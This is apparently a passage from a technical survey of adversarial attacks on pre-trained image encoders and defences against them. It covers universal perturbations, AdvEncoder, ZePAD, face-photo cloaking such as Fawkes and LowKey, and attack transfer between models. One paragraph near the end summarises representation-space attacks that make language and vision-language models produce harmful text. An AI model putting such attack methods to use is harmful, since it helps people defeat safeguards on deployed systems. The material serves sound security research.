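Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested DeACL, the label-free fine-tuning method that had made a DINO encoder resist embedding-level attacks in their classification tests. Earlier work had evaluated such methods only on classification, but they added segmentation and depth heads to the same hardened encoder. Each cell shows the result for the original encoder, then for the hardened one.

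| Task | Unaltered pictures | EmbedAttack | Output-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 76% → 72% | 0% → 55% | 0% → 3% |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 27% → 24% | 1% → 14% | 1% → 1% |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 45% → 36% | 6% → 31% | 6% → 3% |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 56% → 51% | 6% → 30% | 0% → 2% |
| Depth error in metres | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Hardening made ordinary performance worse on every task. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the segmenter lost a fifth of its score, while the classifiers lost between 1 and 4 percentage points. A developer who looked only at classification would have underestimated the loss in performance.

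The protection against EmbedAttack partly carried over, most clearly on Cityscapes, where the hardened encoder kept 31 of its 36 points. Hardening gave almost no protection against the output-level attacks. In the figures Kowalczuk and colleagues report, robustness fell only for SegPGD on Cityscapes, where the score dropped from 6% to 3%. Everywhere else it stayed the same or improved a little, although they write in their abstract that hardening significantly degrades robust performance on other tasks.

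Even on classification, the encoder was never robust against an attacker with the classifier's weights, except to some extent on STL10, so the change of task does not explain its lack of robustness. Its resistance to one kind of attack did not extend to another on any of the three tasks. The evidence comes from one encoder and one method. The fine-tuning used a budget of 4/255, half the test budget, so a smaller test budget might have shown more benefit.

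### Testing an encoder that serves several tasks

Çağatan and colleagues found in 2025 that rankings can change with the task even among encoders that nobody has hardened. They froze eight encoders, seven trained without labels and one with, and attacked heads for several tasks. Under attack, ImageNet classification accuracy ranged from 32.1% to 40.5%, with the encoder trained with labels in the middle at 34.5%. That encoder came last in segmentation, though scores ranged only from 16.5% to 20.5%. In person detection, BYOL fell from second place to sixth and DINO rose from sixth to first.

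Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the task-specific parts of a system may override the robustness of its encoder. Their segmenter and detector were large networks, and each task had its own set of attacks, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared between tasks. Even so, the encoders changed rank between tasks, which rules out choosing one for a detector by its classification results.

The publisher of an encoder can't test every head that others will build, but can train linear heads, which take little compute, for different kinds of task. The publisher should report the results separately, since an average would hide a failure on one task. Each head needs both an output-level attack and an embedding-level one, because EmbedAttack alone would have made the DeACL encoder look fairly safe. For the embedding-level attack, the publisher should try the patch tokens even when the task is classification,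 since attacking them worked well for Pulfer and colleagues.

Testing each task with one strong attack may not be enough either. At 3/255, Belousov and colleagues reduced the segmentation score of the small DINOv2 encoder from 79.3% to 10.5% with PGD, but only to 21.3% with an attack designed to survive image processing. Testing with the second attack alone would have made the undefended model look twice as robust. The results confirm that ordinary encoders remain vulnerable across tasks in 2026, but the team did not test a hardened encoder. The same questions arise for video, where *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) considers an attacker who has a public encoder but does not know the task or data of the system built on it.

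## One perturbation for many images and many users of an encoder

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every picture, so the attacker needs the picture in advance and must run dozens of gradient steps on it. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern, δ, that the attacker can add to any picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the idea for ordinary classifiers and found that a pattern computed on a very small set of pictures also fooled the network on many others. If an attacker computes the pattern on a public encoder, it may work on any picture sent to any system built on that encoder, and people who have never run the encoder can use the pattern.

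For an untargeted attack on the embedding, the attacker solves

maximise the average of d( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over sample pictures x, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Adding a perturbation δ to picture x moves its embedding by roughly J(x)δ, where J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian at x. The same δ can therefore disturb the embeddings of many pictures if the encoder is sensitive to some of the same directions around all of them.

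Ban and Dong applied this to public encoders in 2022 and called the results pre-trained adversarial perturbations (PAP). *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) describes PAP as universal perturbations that an attacker generates from a pre-trained model and uses against different models built on it. PAP raises the activations of the encoder's early layers. Zhou, Li and colleagues explain in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) that the method relies on these layers staying stable when a user fine-tunes the encoder.

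### How AdvEncoder makes its pattern

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* introduced a second method, AdvEncoder, in 2023. The attacker has the encoder but doesn't know its training data or the downstream task, and uses unrelated images as a surrogate dataset.

AdvEncoder trains a generator, a network that turns a fixed list of 100 random numbers into a pattern. At each training step, the attacker clips the pattern to the budget, adds it to a batch of surrogate pictures, passes them through the encoder and updates the generator's weights to lower

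L = L_adv + 5 · L_hfc + L_q

The first term falls as an altered image's embedding becomes less similar to the original's and more similar to those of other images. The second is −‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖, where H is a filter that keeps only high-frequency content (fine texture and sharp edges). The third is the length of the perturbation δ, which keeps the change small.

The high-frequency term makes up for the lack of labels, because a large shift may still leave the embedding among pictures of the same class. AdvEncoder's developers cite evidence that neural networks rely heavily on texture, so they expected that changing a picture's texture would push it out of its class.

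However, this term provides less guidance than labels would. If H is a linear filter, as frequency filters usually are, H(x + δ) − H(x) equals H(δ), which depends on neither the picture nor the encoder. For a pattern of only fine texture, H(δ) = δ, and the last two terms of the loss sum to −4‖δ‖, so they favour the strongest pattern the budget allows. For a completely smooth pattern, they sum to +‖δ‖ and favour a weaker one. The term therefore reflects a general assumption about what fools neural networks, and only L_adv adapts the pattern to the encoder.

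The attacker can also train the generator to produce a patch that replaces 3% of the picture, in the bottom right corner. A patch is visible, but it is easier to use in the physical world.

### What the success rates mean

The tests covered fourteen ways of training an encoder, all with the small ResNet18 architecture and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The perturbation budget was 10/255. An attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's prediction. The table shows averages over the fourteen encoders trained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as the surrogate data. The last column gives what the success rate would be if the classifier gave every altered image the same label and all classes were the same size.

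| Downstream dataset | Classes | Perturbation | Patch | One label for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80.1% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| STL10 | 10 | 56.7% | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 71.9% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 73.6% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The patch results are close to the last column on all four datasets, which suggests that the patch dominates the embedding so strongly that the classifier assigns nearly every picture the same label. A plot in the AdvEncoder paper also shows the embeddings of altered pictures clustered together, away from those of normal pictures. The perturbation was less effective and probably left the original picture with more influence on the embedding.

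The CIFAR-10 row favours the attacker, because the surrogate data come from the downstream task. On STL10, the perturbation's average success rate was 64.3% with ImageNet as the surrogate and 50.1% with traffic signs, so even unsuitable pictures produced a usable attack. But the classifiers were weak. On STL10 they labelled only 61% to 66% of unaltered pictures correctly, and a perturbation easily changes the output of a classifier with narrow margins.

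AdvEncoder's advantage over earlier methods was moderate. On STL10 with six of the encoders, its perturbation succeeded on 53% to 62% of images, compared with 31% to 54% for the best version of PAP. The 2016 method for classifiers, run on the encoder with a classification head for the pre-training data, averaged about 46%, compared with 56% for AdvEncoder. An output-level universal perturbation can therefore also transfer to a new task.

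AdvEncoder also disrupted image search. On STL10, the perturbation reduced mean average precision from between 63% and 81% to between 22% and 25%.

### Four defences against AdvEncoder

AdvEncoder's developers adapted four defences, and none stopped the attack. Adding Gaussian noise to the pictures considerably lowered the model's accuracy but barely affected the perturbation at a noise level of 0.03, and affected the patch even less. The attack stayed strong after a MoCo v2+ encoder was fully fine-tuned, and after pruning removed 10% to 70% of the encoder's weights. Adversarially training the encoder slightly weakened the perturbation, but a stronger perturbation succeeded again, and the patch was unaffected. Adversarial training usually prepares an encoder for small changes spread over the picture, so its failure against a visible patch isn't surprising.

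Zhou and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AdvEncoder, later tested similar defences on traffic signs. They tried nineteen kinds of image processing, including blur, compression and added noise. Even at the highest strength, AdvEncoder's success rate stayed above 40% with all of them, and PAP's stayed above 55% with all but Gaussian blur. Pruning made little difference until it had removed at least 60% of the weights, and by then clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%. After distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the old one, the attacks still had an average success rate above 50%.

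Adversarially training only the linear head also left the attack's average success rate above 50% and lowered clean accuracy. This fits the earlier argument that a head cannot restore information the encoder has lost.

### Steering a classifier the attacker has never seen

Making a classifier output one particular label is harder than causing an arbitrary error, because the attacker does not know which labels exist or where the target label's region of the embedding space lies.

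A further difficulty for a universal targeted pattern is that, to match a target picture t, it has to move the embedding of each picture x by a different vector, f(t) − f(x). In a linear encoder, a fixed pattern adds the same vector to every embedding, so it cannot give pictures of a cat and a ship the same embedding. The pattern can work only if the encoder responds to it so strongly that the rest of the picture hardly affects the embedding. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) presented effective targeted universal perturbations, but against a known model.

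Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, therefore gave up the single pattern. Their generator G receives the picture and outputs a perturbation made for it, so the altered picture is x + G(x). During training, the attacker lowers

2 · ‖f(x + G(x)) − f(t)‖ + ‖G(x)‖

where t is a "threat image" that the attacker has chosen. The attacker still trains only one network, and afterwards each new picture needs a single pass through it, with no gradient steps.

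Petrov and Kwiatkowska's impersonation test in 2022 was already a targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, although Lei and colleagues call theirs the first. The attack by Lei and colleagues is new in using a single generator for many pictures.

They tested ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average share of altered pictures that received the threat image's label.

| Attacker's pictures | CIFAR-10 task | STL10 task | ANIMALS10 task |
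|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

The attacker's choice of pictures mattered most when the attack was tested on ANIMALS10, a set of animal photographs. When the attacker used CIFAR-10, the success rate on ANIMALS10 ranged from 21% for MoCo v3 to 98% for SupCon. On seven of the encoders, Lei and colleagues also optimised one fixed pattern for all pictures, using ANIMALS10 as the attacker's data. Its average success rate was 35% on CIFAR-10, 76% on STL10 and 9% on ANIMALS10, whereas the generator reached almost 100% on all three.

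A targeted attack doesn't always let the attacker predict the label. Lei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the classifier gives the altered picture the same label as the threat image, whatever that label is. Some of their threat images show an elephant, a butterfly or a spider, none of which is a class in CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier must give these images other labels, and an attacker who has never seen the classifier can't know which. To force a particular label, the attacker still has to guess which labels the product uses and pick a threat image that the product will classify as expected.

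The attack still worked after the encoder was fine-tuned on STL10. On five of six encoders, 97.7% to 100% of altered pictures still received the threat image's label, and on the sixth, ReSSL, 70.7% to 97.1% did. However, all six had been easy to attack before fine-tuning, with success rates of at least 98.9% on STL10 when the attacker used CIFAR-10. The test left out BYOL, W-MSE and MoCo v3, which had been harder to attack. Lei and colleagues wanted the attack to withstand common defences, but fine-tuning is the only one they report testing.

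### A defence with three encoders

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, had proposed a defence three months earlier. Their method, ZePAD, combines several encoders so that a perturbation made for one is less likely to mislead the whole system. The defender builds it as follows:

1. Take the public encoder that needs protection and a second public encoder that learned by a different method, usually BYOL.
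2. Fine-tune both on perturbed pictures. The loss rewards correct labels and also keeps the distances between the embeddings of perturbed pictures similar to those between their originals.
3. Train a third encoder on unaltered local pictures only.
4. Freeze all three encoders and train a three-layer classification head on each.

When a picture arrives, each branch (an encoder with its head) outputs a probability for every class. If m is a branch's highest probability, its confidence is

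c = m · exp( 3(m − 0.5) )

The system weights each branch's probabilities by its confidence divided by the sum of all three confidences, then adds them up. A branch that is 90% sure has a confidence of about 3.0 and one that is 50% sure has 0.5, so the first counts six times as much. The idea is that the third branch will be more confident on ordinary pictures, and the two hardened branches on perturbed pictures.

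The table shows average accuracy for eleven encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with AdvEncoder at a budget of 10/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. In the last column, the defender fine-tuned the encoder on CIFAR-10 and then used it for a different task.

| Task | No defence | ZePAD, tuned on the task | ZePAD, tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.6% / 52.0% | 82.5% / 73.1% | 84.9% / 73.2% |
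| ANIMALS10 | 88.5% / 54.2% | 98.1% / 88.5% | 92.1% / 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% / 17.2% | 94.5% / 74.9% | 83.3% / 55.0% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1% / 33.2% | 73.4% / 62.5% | 65.3% / 51.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4% / 13.1% | 94.6% / 87.0% | 77.1% / 59.5% |

ZePAD clearly improved accuracy under this attack, and average clean accuracy hardly fell on any task. But the large gains in clean accuracy are probably not due to the defence. On house numbers, the undefended classifier uses an encoder trained on animals and vehicles, while ZePAD trains its encoders on house numbers. When the defender tuned on CIFAR-10 instead, the gain shrank from 28 points to 11. A fairer baseline would be a single encoder with the same amount of ordinary training on the task.

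Tests of the individual parts suggest that much of the protection comes from adding encoders that the attacker did not target. For a DINO encoder on ANIMALS10, accuracy under attack was 35.5% without a defence, 59.4% with three encoders and no adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.7% with the full method. The confidence formula contributed little. Replacing it with a plain average lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 77.7% to 75.8%.

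In Lei and colleagues' white-box scenario, the attacker also has the second public encoder. Average accuracy under attack stayed between 75.6% and 89.1% on five datasets but was 52.4% on the 20 ImageNet classes. For one pair of encoders, SwAV and MoCo v2+, accuracy on those ImageNet classes was 30.8% under attack, compared with 68.7% on clean pictures.

This attacker still had no access to much of the system. Lei and colleagues report no adaptive attack on ZePAD, meaning one optimised against the fine-tuned encoders, the third encoder and the weighting rule together. An adaptive attacker could try to make one branch give a wrong answer with high confidence, which would increase that branch's weight. Without the defender's private weights, they could build a similar system from the published recipe and attack that. No test of ZePAD against the same group's targeted attack has been reported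 either.

A larger perturbation budget weakens the defence too. On CIFAR-10 with five encoders, average accuracy under attack fell from 79.5% at 10/255 to 57.8% at 16/255. ZePAD increased batch processing time by about 30% and more than doubled memory use. Training takes more computation than hardening one encoder, although a defender can reuse the hardened encoders for several tasks.

### How much of the weakness fine-tuning removes

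Ordinary fine-tuning is much cheaper, and many users do it anyway to improve accuracy. Suppose it changes the encoder from f to f + u. For a perturbed picture x' and its target t, the distance after fine-tuning is at most

‖f(x') − f(t)‖ + ‖u(x') − u(t)‖

A close match between the embeddings of x' and t therefore survives unless fine-tuning changes them differently. Training on ordinary pictures is not designed to separate them, though a large update may do so by accident.

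The size of the update may explain why the evidence seems to conflict. Lei and colleagues argue that their targeted attack survived because the encoder's weights changed so little. Pulfer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed most of their perturbations' effect, while LoRA removed little. *Downstream Transfer Attack* notes that full fine-tuning becomes inefficient as models grow. Users of large encoders therefore have a practical reason to choose lighter methods like LoRA, which protected less in Pulfer and colleagues' tests.

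A user can also fine-tune on perturbed pictures. Zhou and colleagues designed Gen-AF, a two-stage method for this. The first stage trains the encoder on perturbed pictures at a very low learning rate and the classifier at a normal one, while preserving the relative positions of clean embeddings. The second stage freezes the layers that matter most for robustness and trains the others on clean pictures to recover accuracy. The ZePAD study compared Gen-AF with three general methods of adversarial training on the STL10 task, using a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet.

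| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.1% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 22.2% | 19.0% |
| MART | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| ZePAD | 82.1% | 73.3% |

Two of the general methods left the classifier less accurate under attack than no defence, because they damaged the encoder's ability to recognise ordinary pictures. Gen-AF did much better. The ZePAD study's introduction says that Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%, but the study's own tables list the undefended encoder at 66.1%, so Gen-AF's effect on clean accuracy depends on which baseline is right.

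Fine-tuning that defeats an old perturbation may leave the network open to a new one. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, the researchers fine-tuned a classifier on a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures, computed new perturbations for the resulting network and repeated the process. After the second round, a newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 80.0% of pictures. Computing it required the fine-tuned weights, so a user who keeps those weights private makes this attack harder. If the user publishes the fine-tuned model, an attacker can use its weights to compute a new perturbation.

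## When the encoder changes: face-photo cloaking and transfer between models

An attacker who cannot get an encoder's new weights has to rely on an old perturbation. The exact-match argument doesn't show that it will still work, because two pictures with the same embedding in one encoder may have quite different embeddings in another. In the 2016 experiment, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered pictures, though usually not as the guide's class.

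People cloak photographs of their faces by altering them before posting, so that a company that collects the photographs can't use them to recognise the same people later. Technically, the person is the attacker and the company is the defender, although the purpose is privacy. Cloaking depends on perturbations that carry over from one encoder to another, because the person doesn't know which encoder the company uses now or will use in five years.

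A face recogniser usually stores a gallery of embeddings computed from photographs with known names. Given a new photograph, for instance from a street camera, it computes the embedding and returns the name attached to the nearest one in the gallery. Some recognisers instead train a classifier on the named photographs. In both designs, cloaking alters only the named photographs.

### Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented a program that gives a person's photographs the features of somebody else. For each photograph x it solves

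minimise ‖f(x') − f(x_T)‖ over altered photographs x', subject to visible difference < ρ

where x_T is a photograph of another person, T. This is a targeted embedding-level attack, except that the limit applies to a score for structural difference between two pictures instead of the change in each pixel value. Fawkes picks T from a set of candidates by choosing the person whose average embedding is farthest from the user's own photographs. Having a target makes the search easier. It also avoids extreme embeddings, which a company could spot as outliers.

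If a company trains its recogniser on Alice's cloaked photographs, the recogniser learns to associate Alice with the region near T. An unaltered photograph of her then falls in a region where nobody is labelled "Alice", and the recogniser returns the closest person. For this to work, someone else in the company's database must be closer to Alice's unaltered photographs than her cloaked ones are, but T doesn't have to be in the database. In a test, cloaking protected the user 68% of the time when the recogniser contained only two people, and over 99% of the time when it contained more than six.

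Protection was complete when the user and the company had the same encoder, but when their encoders differed, the cloaks moved the embeddings only slightly. Shan and colleagues solved this by adversarially training the user's encoder for ten more epochs and computing the cloaks on that version. Protection then ranged from 95% to 100% across four encoders, one for each pairing of two training datasets and two architectures.

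They also tested the cloaks on three commercial services. Cloaks from the ordinary encoder gave 100% protection at Microsoft, 34% at Amazon and 0% at Face++, while cloaks from the adversarially trained encoder gave 100% at all three. However, this test used only one researcher's face, with 50 photographs uploaded under that person's name and 32 used for testing.

### LowKey

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected that large recognisers search a gallery using a frozen encoder rather than training on each person's photographs. LowKey therefore aims to move the gallery embeddings away from where the person's new photographs will land, without choosing another person to imitate. It maximises the distance from the original embedding, averaged over four encoders, minus a penalty for visible changes.

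Two details of the objective help the perturbation work against unknown recognisers. The distance is computed after the usual face detection, alignment and cropping, so the perturbation is fitted to the pixels an encoder will receive. Half of the distance terms also use a blurred copy of the altered photograph, which favours smooth patterns that survive blurring.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey and Fawkes on FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity photographs, by cloaking the gallery photographs of 100 people. The table shows how often the services still recognised them. "Top 50" means the right person was among the 50 closest matches, which may be enough for police compiling a list of suspects.

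| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery | Gallery cloaked with Fawkes | Gallery cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Fawkes results are far below the 100% protection that Shan and colleagues reported. Cherepanova and colleagues criticise the earlier test for its small gallery, but a larger gallery should have helped Fawkes, since cloaks worked better when the recogniser could identify more people. The earlier test also used only one face, which is a more likely weakness.

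LowKey's results on the two services show that keeping an encoder secret is not enough to stop an attack. Much of this success came from using the ensemble. When Cherepanova and colleagues computed perturbations on one encoder, top-50 recognition fell to 0.4% on that encoder but stayed between 34% and 53% on four encoders with a different architecture. When they used the ensemble of four, recognition was 2.4% to 4.2% on four encoders outside the ensemble. However, those encoders were trained on the same data as the ensemble, which probably made transfer easier.

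### A published photograph cannot be changed

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that both tools fail because the user has to choose a perturbation before posting the photograph, while the company can keep the photograph and choose its encoder later. The perturbation therefore has to fool every encoder the company might adopt for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. Later improvements to the cloak don't protect photographs the company already has.

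The test used FaceScrub photographs of 530 celebrities and a recogniser that returns the name of the person in the nearest gallery photograph. In each of 20 runs, a different celebrity cloaked all of their gallery photographs. Without a countermeasure, the recogniser failed on 55% to 77% of that person's new photographs, compared with 8% for people who had not used a cloak.

The first countermeasure was to train an encoder on cloaked photographs. Both cloaking tools are public, so a company can run them on faces it already has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on original and cloaked photographs of 265 people, labelling both versions with the same name, and then tested it on other people. Its error rate was no higher for cloaked users than for everyone else. The attack was fixed before training began, which made the task much easier than ordinary adversarial training, where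 the encoder has to withstand attacks computed on its finished version.

A company could also wait for a better encoder. The first release of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only on its source encoder, the one used to compute the cloaks. The April 2021 version caused a 100% error rate on its own source encoder and transferred to several others, but failed on MagFace, a face encoder published a month earlier. When a user cloaked half of their photographs with the old version and half with the new one, the error rate on the new version's source encoder was only 6%. A single unaltered photograph in the gallery also weakened current cloaks considerably.

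The evidence for waiting is weaker for LowKey, which still worked on MagFace. It failed only on a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on faces gave over 95% accuracy but removed most of CLIP's resistance to the cloaks. They restored it by averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original encoders, with 60% of the weight on the fine-tuned one. The averaged encoder had 92% accuracy on FaceScrub and a 16% error rate on LowKey users, so the cloak still roughly doubled the errors. They also seem to have chosen the mixture partly for its resistance to the cloaks, which a company unaware of them could not have measured.

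To test whether perturbations generally lose their effect over time, they used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to create images that fooled four ImageNet classifiers from 2015 or earlier, then tried those images on later models. The table shows some of the results.

| Later model | Year | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 77% | 11% |
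| DPN-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The trend supports their argument, but the old attack still lowered the 2020 model's score by 26 points, so their description of it as "near-ineffective" on later models is too strong. Factors other than age also matter, since the 2018 model resisted the attack much better than the 2019 one. A company that waits will probably get an encoder that old cloaks affect less, though the next one may not be an improvement. Training on cloaked photographs is a more dependable countermeasure and doesn't require waiting.

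Even a cloak that worked forever would help few adults, because a company could match new photographs against old ones that people posted before cloaking tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against intrusive face recognition instead of better cloaks.

### Newer tests of face-privacy tools

A more recent paper, *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), examined the evaluations of thirteen face-privacy methods and found that published protection rates can be too high even when the encoder's weights stay the same. Many of the evaluations shrink the whole photograph to the size the encoder expects. Real recognisers detect the face, rotate and scale it to a standard position, and crop it, so the encoder receives different pixels.

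They put the same altered photographs through both procedures and counted a photograph as protected if it no longer matched its original. Average protection on recognisers held out from the attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3% for a standard gradient attack, and from 92.9% to 86.0% for their own attack, which uses smoother patterns. On three modern recognisers that neither attack had used, realistic processing removed a larger share of the protection, 90% to 98% for the gradient attack and 20% to 69% for their own.

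Most of the damage came from a mismatch in resampling, since cropping and scaling put the perturbation on a different pixel grid. Moving the grid by half a pixel weakened the standard attack by up to 55.5 percentage points. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the objective, protection on unseen recognisers and one commercial service rose by 24 to 58 points. LowKey had already done this in 2021, but later methods dropped it.

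These results suggest that careful design makes cloaking more feasible, at least against today's recognisers, although it looks more fragile in careless tests. Neither they nor *AuraMask* (2026) answers the objection about future encoders. *AuraMask* tests a tool that hides its perturbations in decorative image filters, comparing it with Fawkes and LowKey on the ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet families of encoders. All of these are older than Fawkes, so a high score on them would be little evidence of how the tool would perform against a recogniser that a company adopts next year.

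### Slightly robust source encoders

Shan and colleagues found that cloaks computed on an adversarially trained encoder transferred better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, examined how much adversarial training is best. Their source encoders were ten versions of ResNet50, trained to withstand perturbations of different sizes, from a Euclidean length of 0 (ordinary training) to 5.

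For each source encoder, they altered 990 pictures to match the embeddings of ten target pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They then measured the cosine similarity between each altered picture and its target in twelve other networks. The table shows some of the averages.

| Network tested | Source robustness 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
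| DenseNet121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| ViT | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because unrelated pictures are more similar in some embedding spaces than in others. On every network, the match improved when the source encoder was slightly robust and worsened again when it was very robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely partly on fragile features specific to each network. In their account, a slightly robust encoder relies more on features that other networks share, while a very robust one ignores many of the features that ordinary networks use. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

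Some of the matches were poor even at their best. The similarity on ViT was 0.20, which corresponds to a distance of 1.26 between embeddings of length 1, much too far for the exact-match argument to apply.

A related experiment tested an output-level attack aimed at a chosen class. It succeeded against CLIP 0.4% of the time with an ordinary source network, 11.2% with a source network of robustness 0.1 and 26.7% with one of robustness 1. Publishing an adversarially trained encoder may therefore also help attackers attack other encoders.

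### Disrupting features that many networks share

An untargeted attack needs less precision. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces dSVA, which uses two encoders, DINO and MAE. DINO mainly captures overall shapes, while MAE captures more local texture. The attacker trains a generator to make perturbations that lower the cosine similarity between the original and altered pictures' feature vectors in both encoders, with more weight on the parts of the picture that receive the most attention.

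Training requires neither labels nor a classifier. With DINO and MAE as the encoders and a budget of 10/255, the perturbations fooled twelve unseen ImageNet classifiers on 41% to 97% of pictures, depending on the classifier. Using both encoders worked better than using either alone against every classifier. On MaxViT, for example, the rate was 21% with DINO, 32% with MAE and 41% with both.

dSVA beat every attack it was compared with on seven of the twelve classifiers. On the three whose architecture resembled that of the other attacks' source networks, the older attacks did better. The test also kept to one domain: DINO, MAE and the generator had all learned from ImageNet pictures, and the classifiers had to label ImageNet pictures. Wu and colleagues counted any successful fooling, not only a chosen label, so the results show that errors transfer between encoders without showing that embedding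 matches do.

### Changing an input and changing an internal vector

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that "data-space" attacks, which change the input, can transfer between models, but "representation-space" attacks don't unless the models' internal vectors are geometrically aligned. Representation-space attacks perturb the vector itself, which is the other sense of "embedding-space attack" mentioned earlier. An embedding-level attack changes the input, so it is a data-space attack, and their argument doesn't contradict the findings above.

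The proof uses two networks with identical outputs but different embeddings. The first has the embedding φ(x) and computes the score w · φ(x). The second has the embedding Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel in the second score, so any change to x has the same effect on both scores.

If an attacker instead adds a vector δ to the embedding, the first score changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network changes the second score by an average of about √(2/(πH)) times as much as the first, ignoring sign. With 1,024 dimensions, that is about 2.5%, and half the time the second score moves in the opposite direction to the first.

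By the same algebra, embedding matching has the opposite result and does transfer. If φ(x') = φ(t), then Q⁻¹φ(x') = Q⁻¹φ(t), so the two pictures also match in the second network. But two independently trained encoders usually differ by more than a matrix, so neither conclusion follows for them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their model is too simple to represent real networks.

The main image experiment used ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on unseen copies, while perturbations of inner layers mostly failed. The pixel attack targeted a class label, not an embedding, and its smallest budget was 0.25, or 64 levels out of 255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The result is therefore weak evidence about small perturbations that target an embedding.

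The language-model tests also changed internal vectors. Perturbations that made one model produce harmful text almost never worked on independently developed models, but they worked across 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning. Cosine similarities between the internal vectors of those versions were above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

Attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are harder to classify. Earlier studies found that pictures altered to make one such model give harmful answers did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues treat these pictures as similar to representation-space attacks because the language model receives them only after an image encoder and a projector, a small network that turns image embeddings into vectors the language model can use. They found little similarity between different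 models' vectors after the projector. When they changed those vectors directly, the attacks transferred. These results may explain the earlier failures, but the attackers in those studies still changed the input pictures, and they wanted particular text rather than a matching embedding. Whether an embedding match transfers has to be measured for each pair of encoders.

### Replacing, hiding or combining encoders

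Replacing the encoder works best as a defence when the perturbation is already fixed, as in a cloaked photograph or a published universal pattern. When an attacker uploads an altered picture to a running service, the encoder is already in place and the attacker can adapt the picture to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that CLIP, which resisted LowKey, would still be vulnerable to a cloak computed for CLIP.

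The replacement encoder also has to respond differently to small changes in the picture. Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly permuting a model's weights might stop attacks on its internal vectors. But shuffling or rotating the embedding doesn't stop an attack that alters the input, because two pictures with the same embedding still have the same embedding afterwards. Light fine-tuning may also change the encoder too little, since some perturbations survived LoRA.

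Replacing the encoder could become either more or less useful. The ImageNet results up to 2020 suggest that perturbations lose their effect as models improve. But Gupta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the internal representations of large models are becoming more alike, which could make attacks transfer more widely.

Keeping the encoder secret makes an attack less reliable, especially one that needs a particular answer, and prevents the attacker from checking the result before sending the picture. It doesn't guarantee protection, as LowKey's results against Amazon's and Microsoft's systems show. An attack that works on a quarter of pictures, as with CLIP, may also be enough for someone who can send many and needs only one to work.

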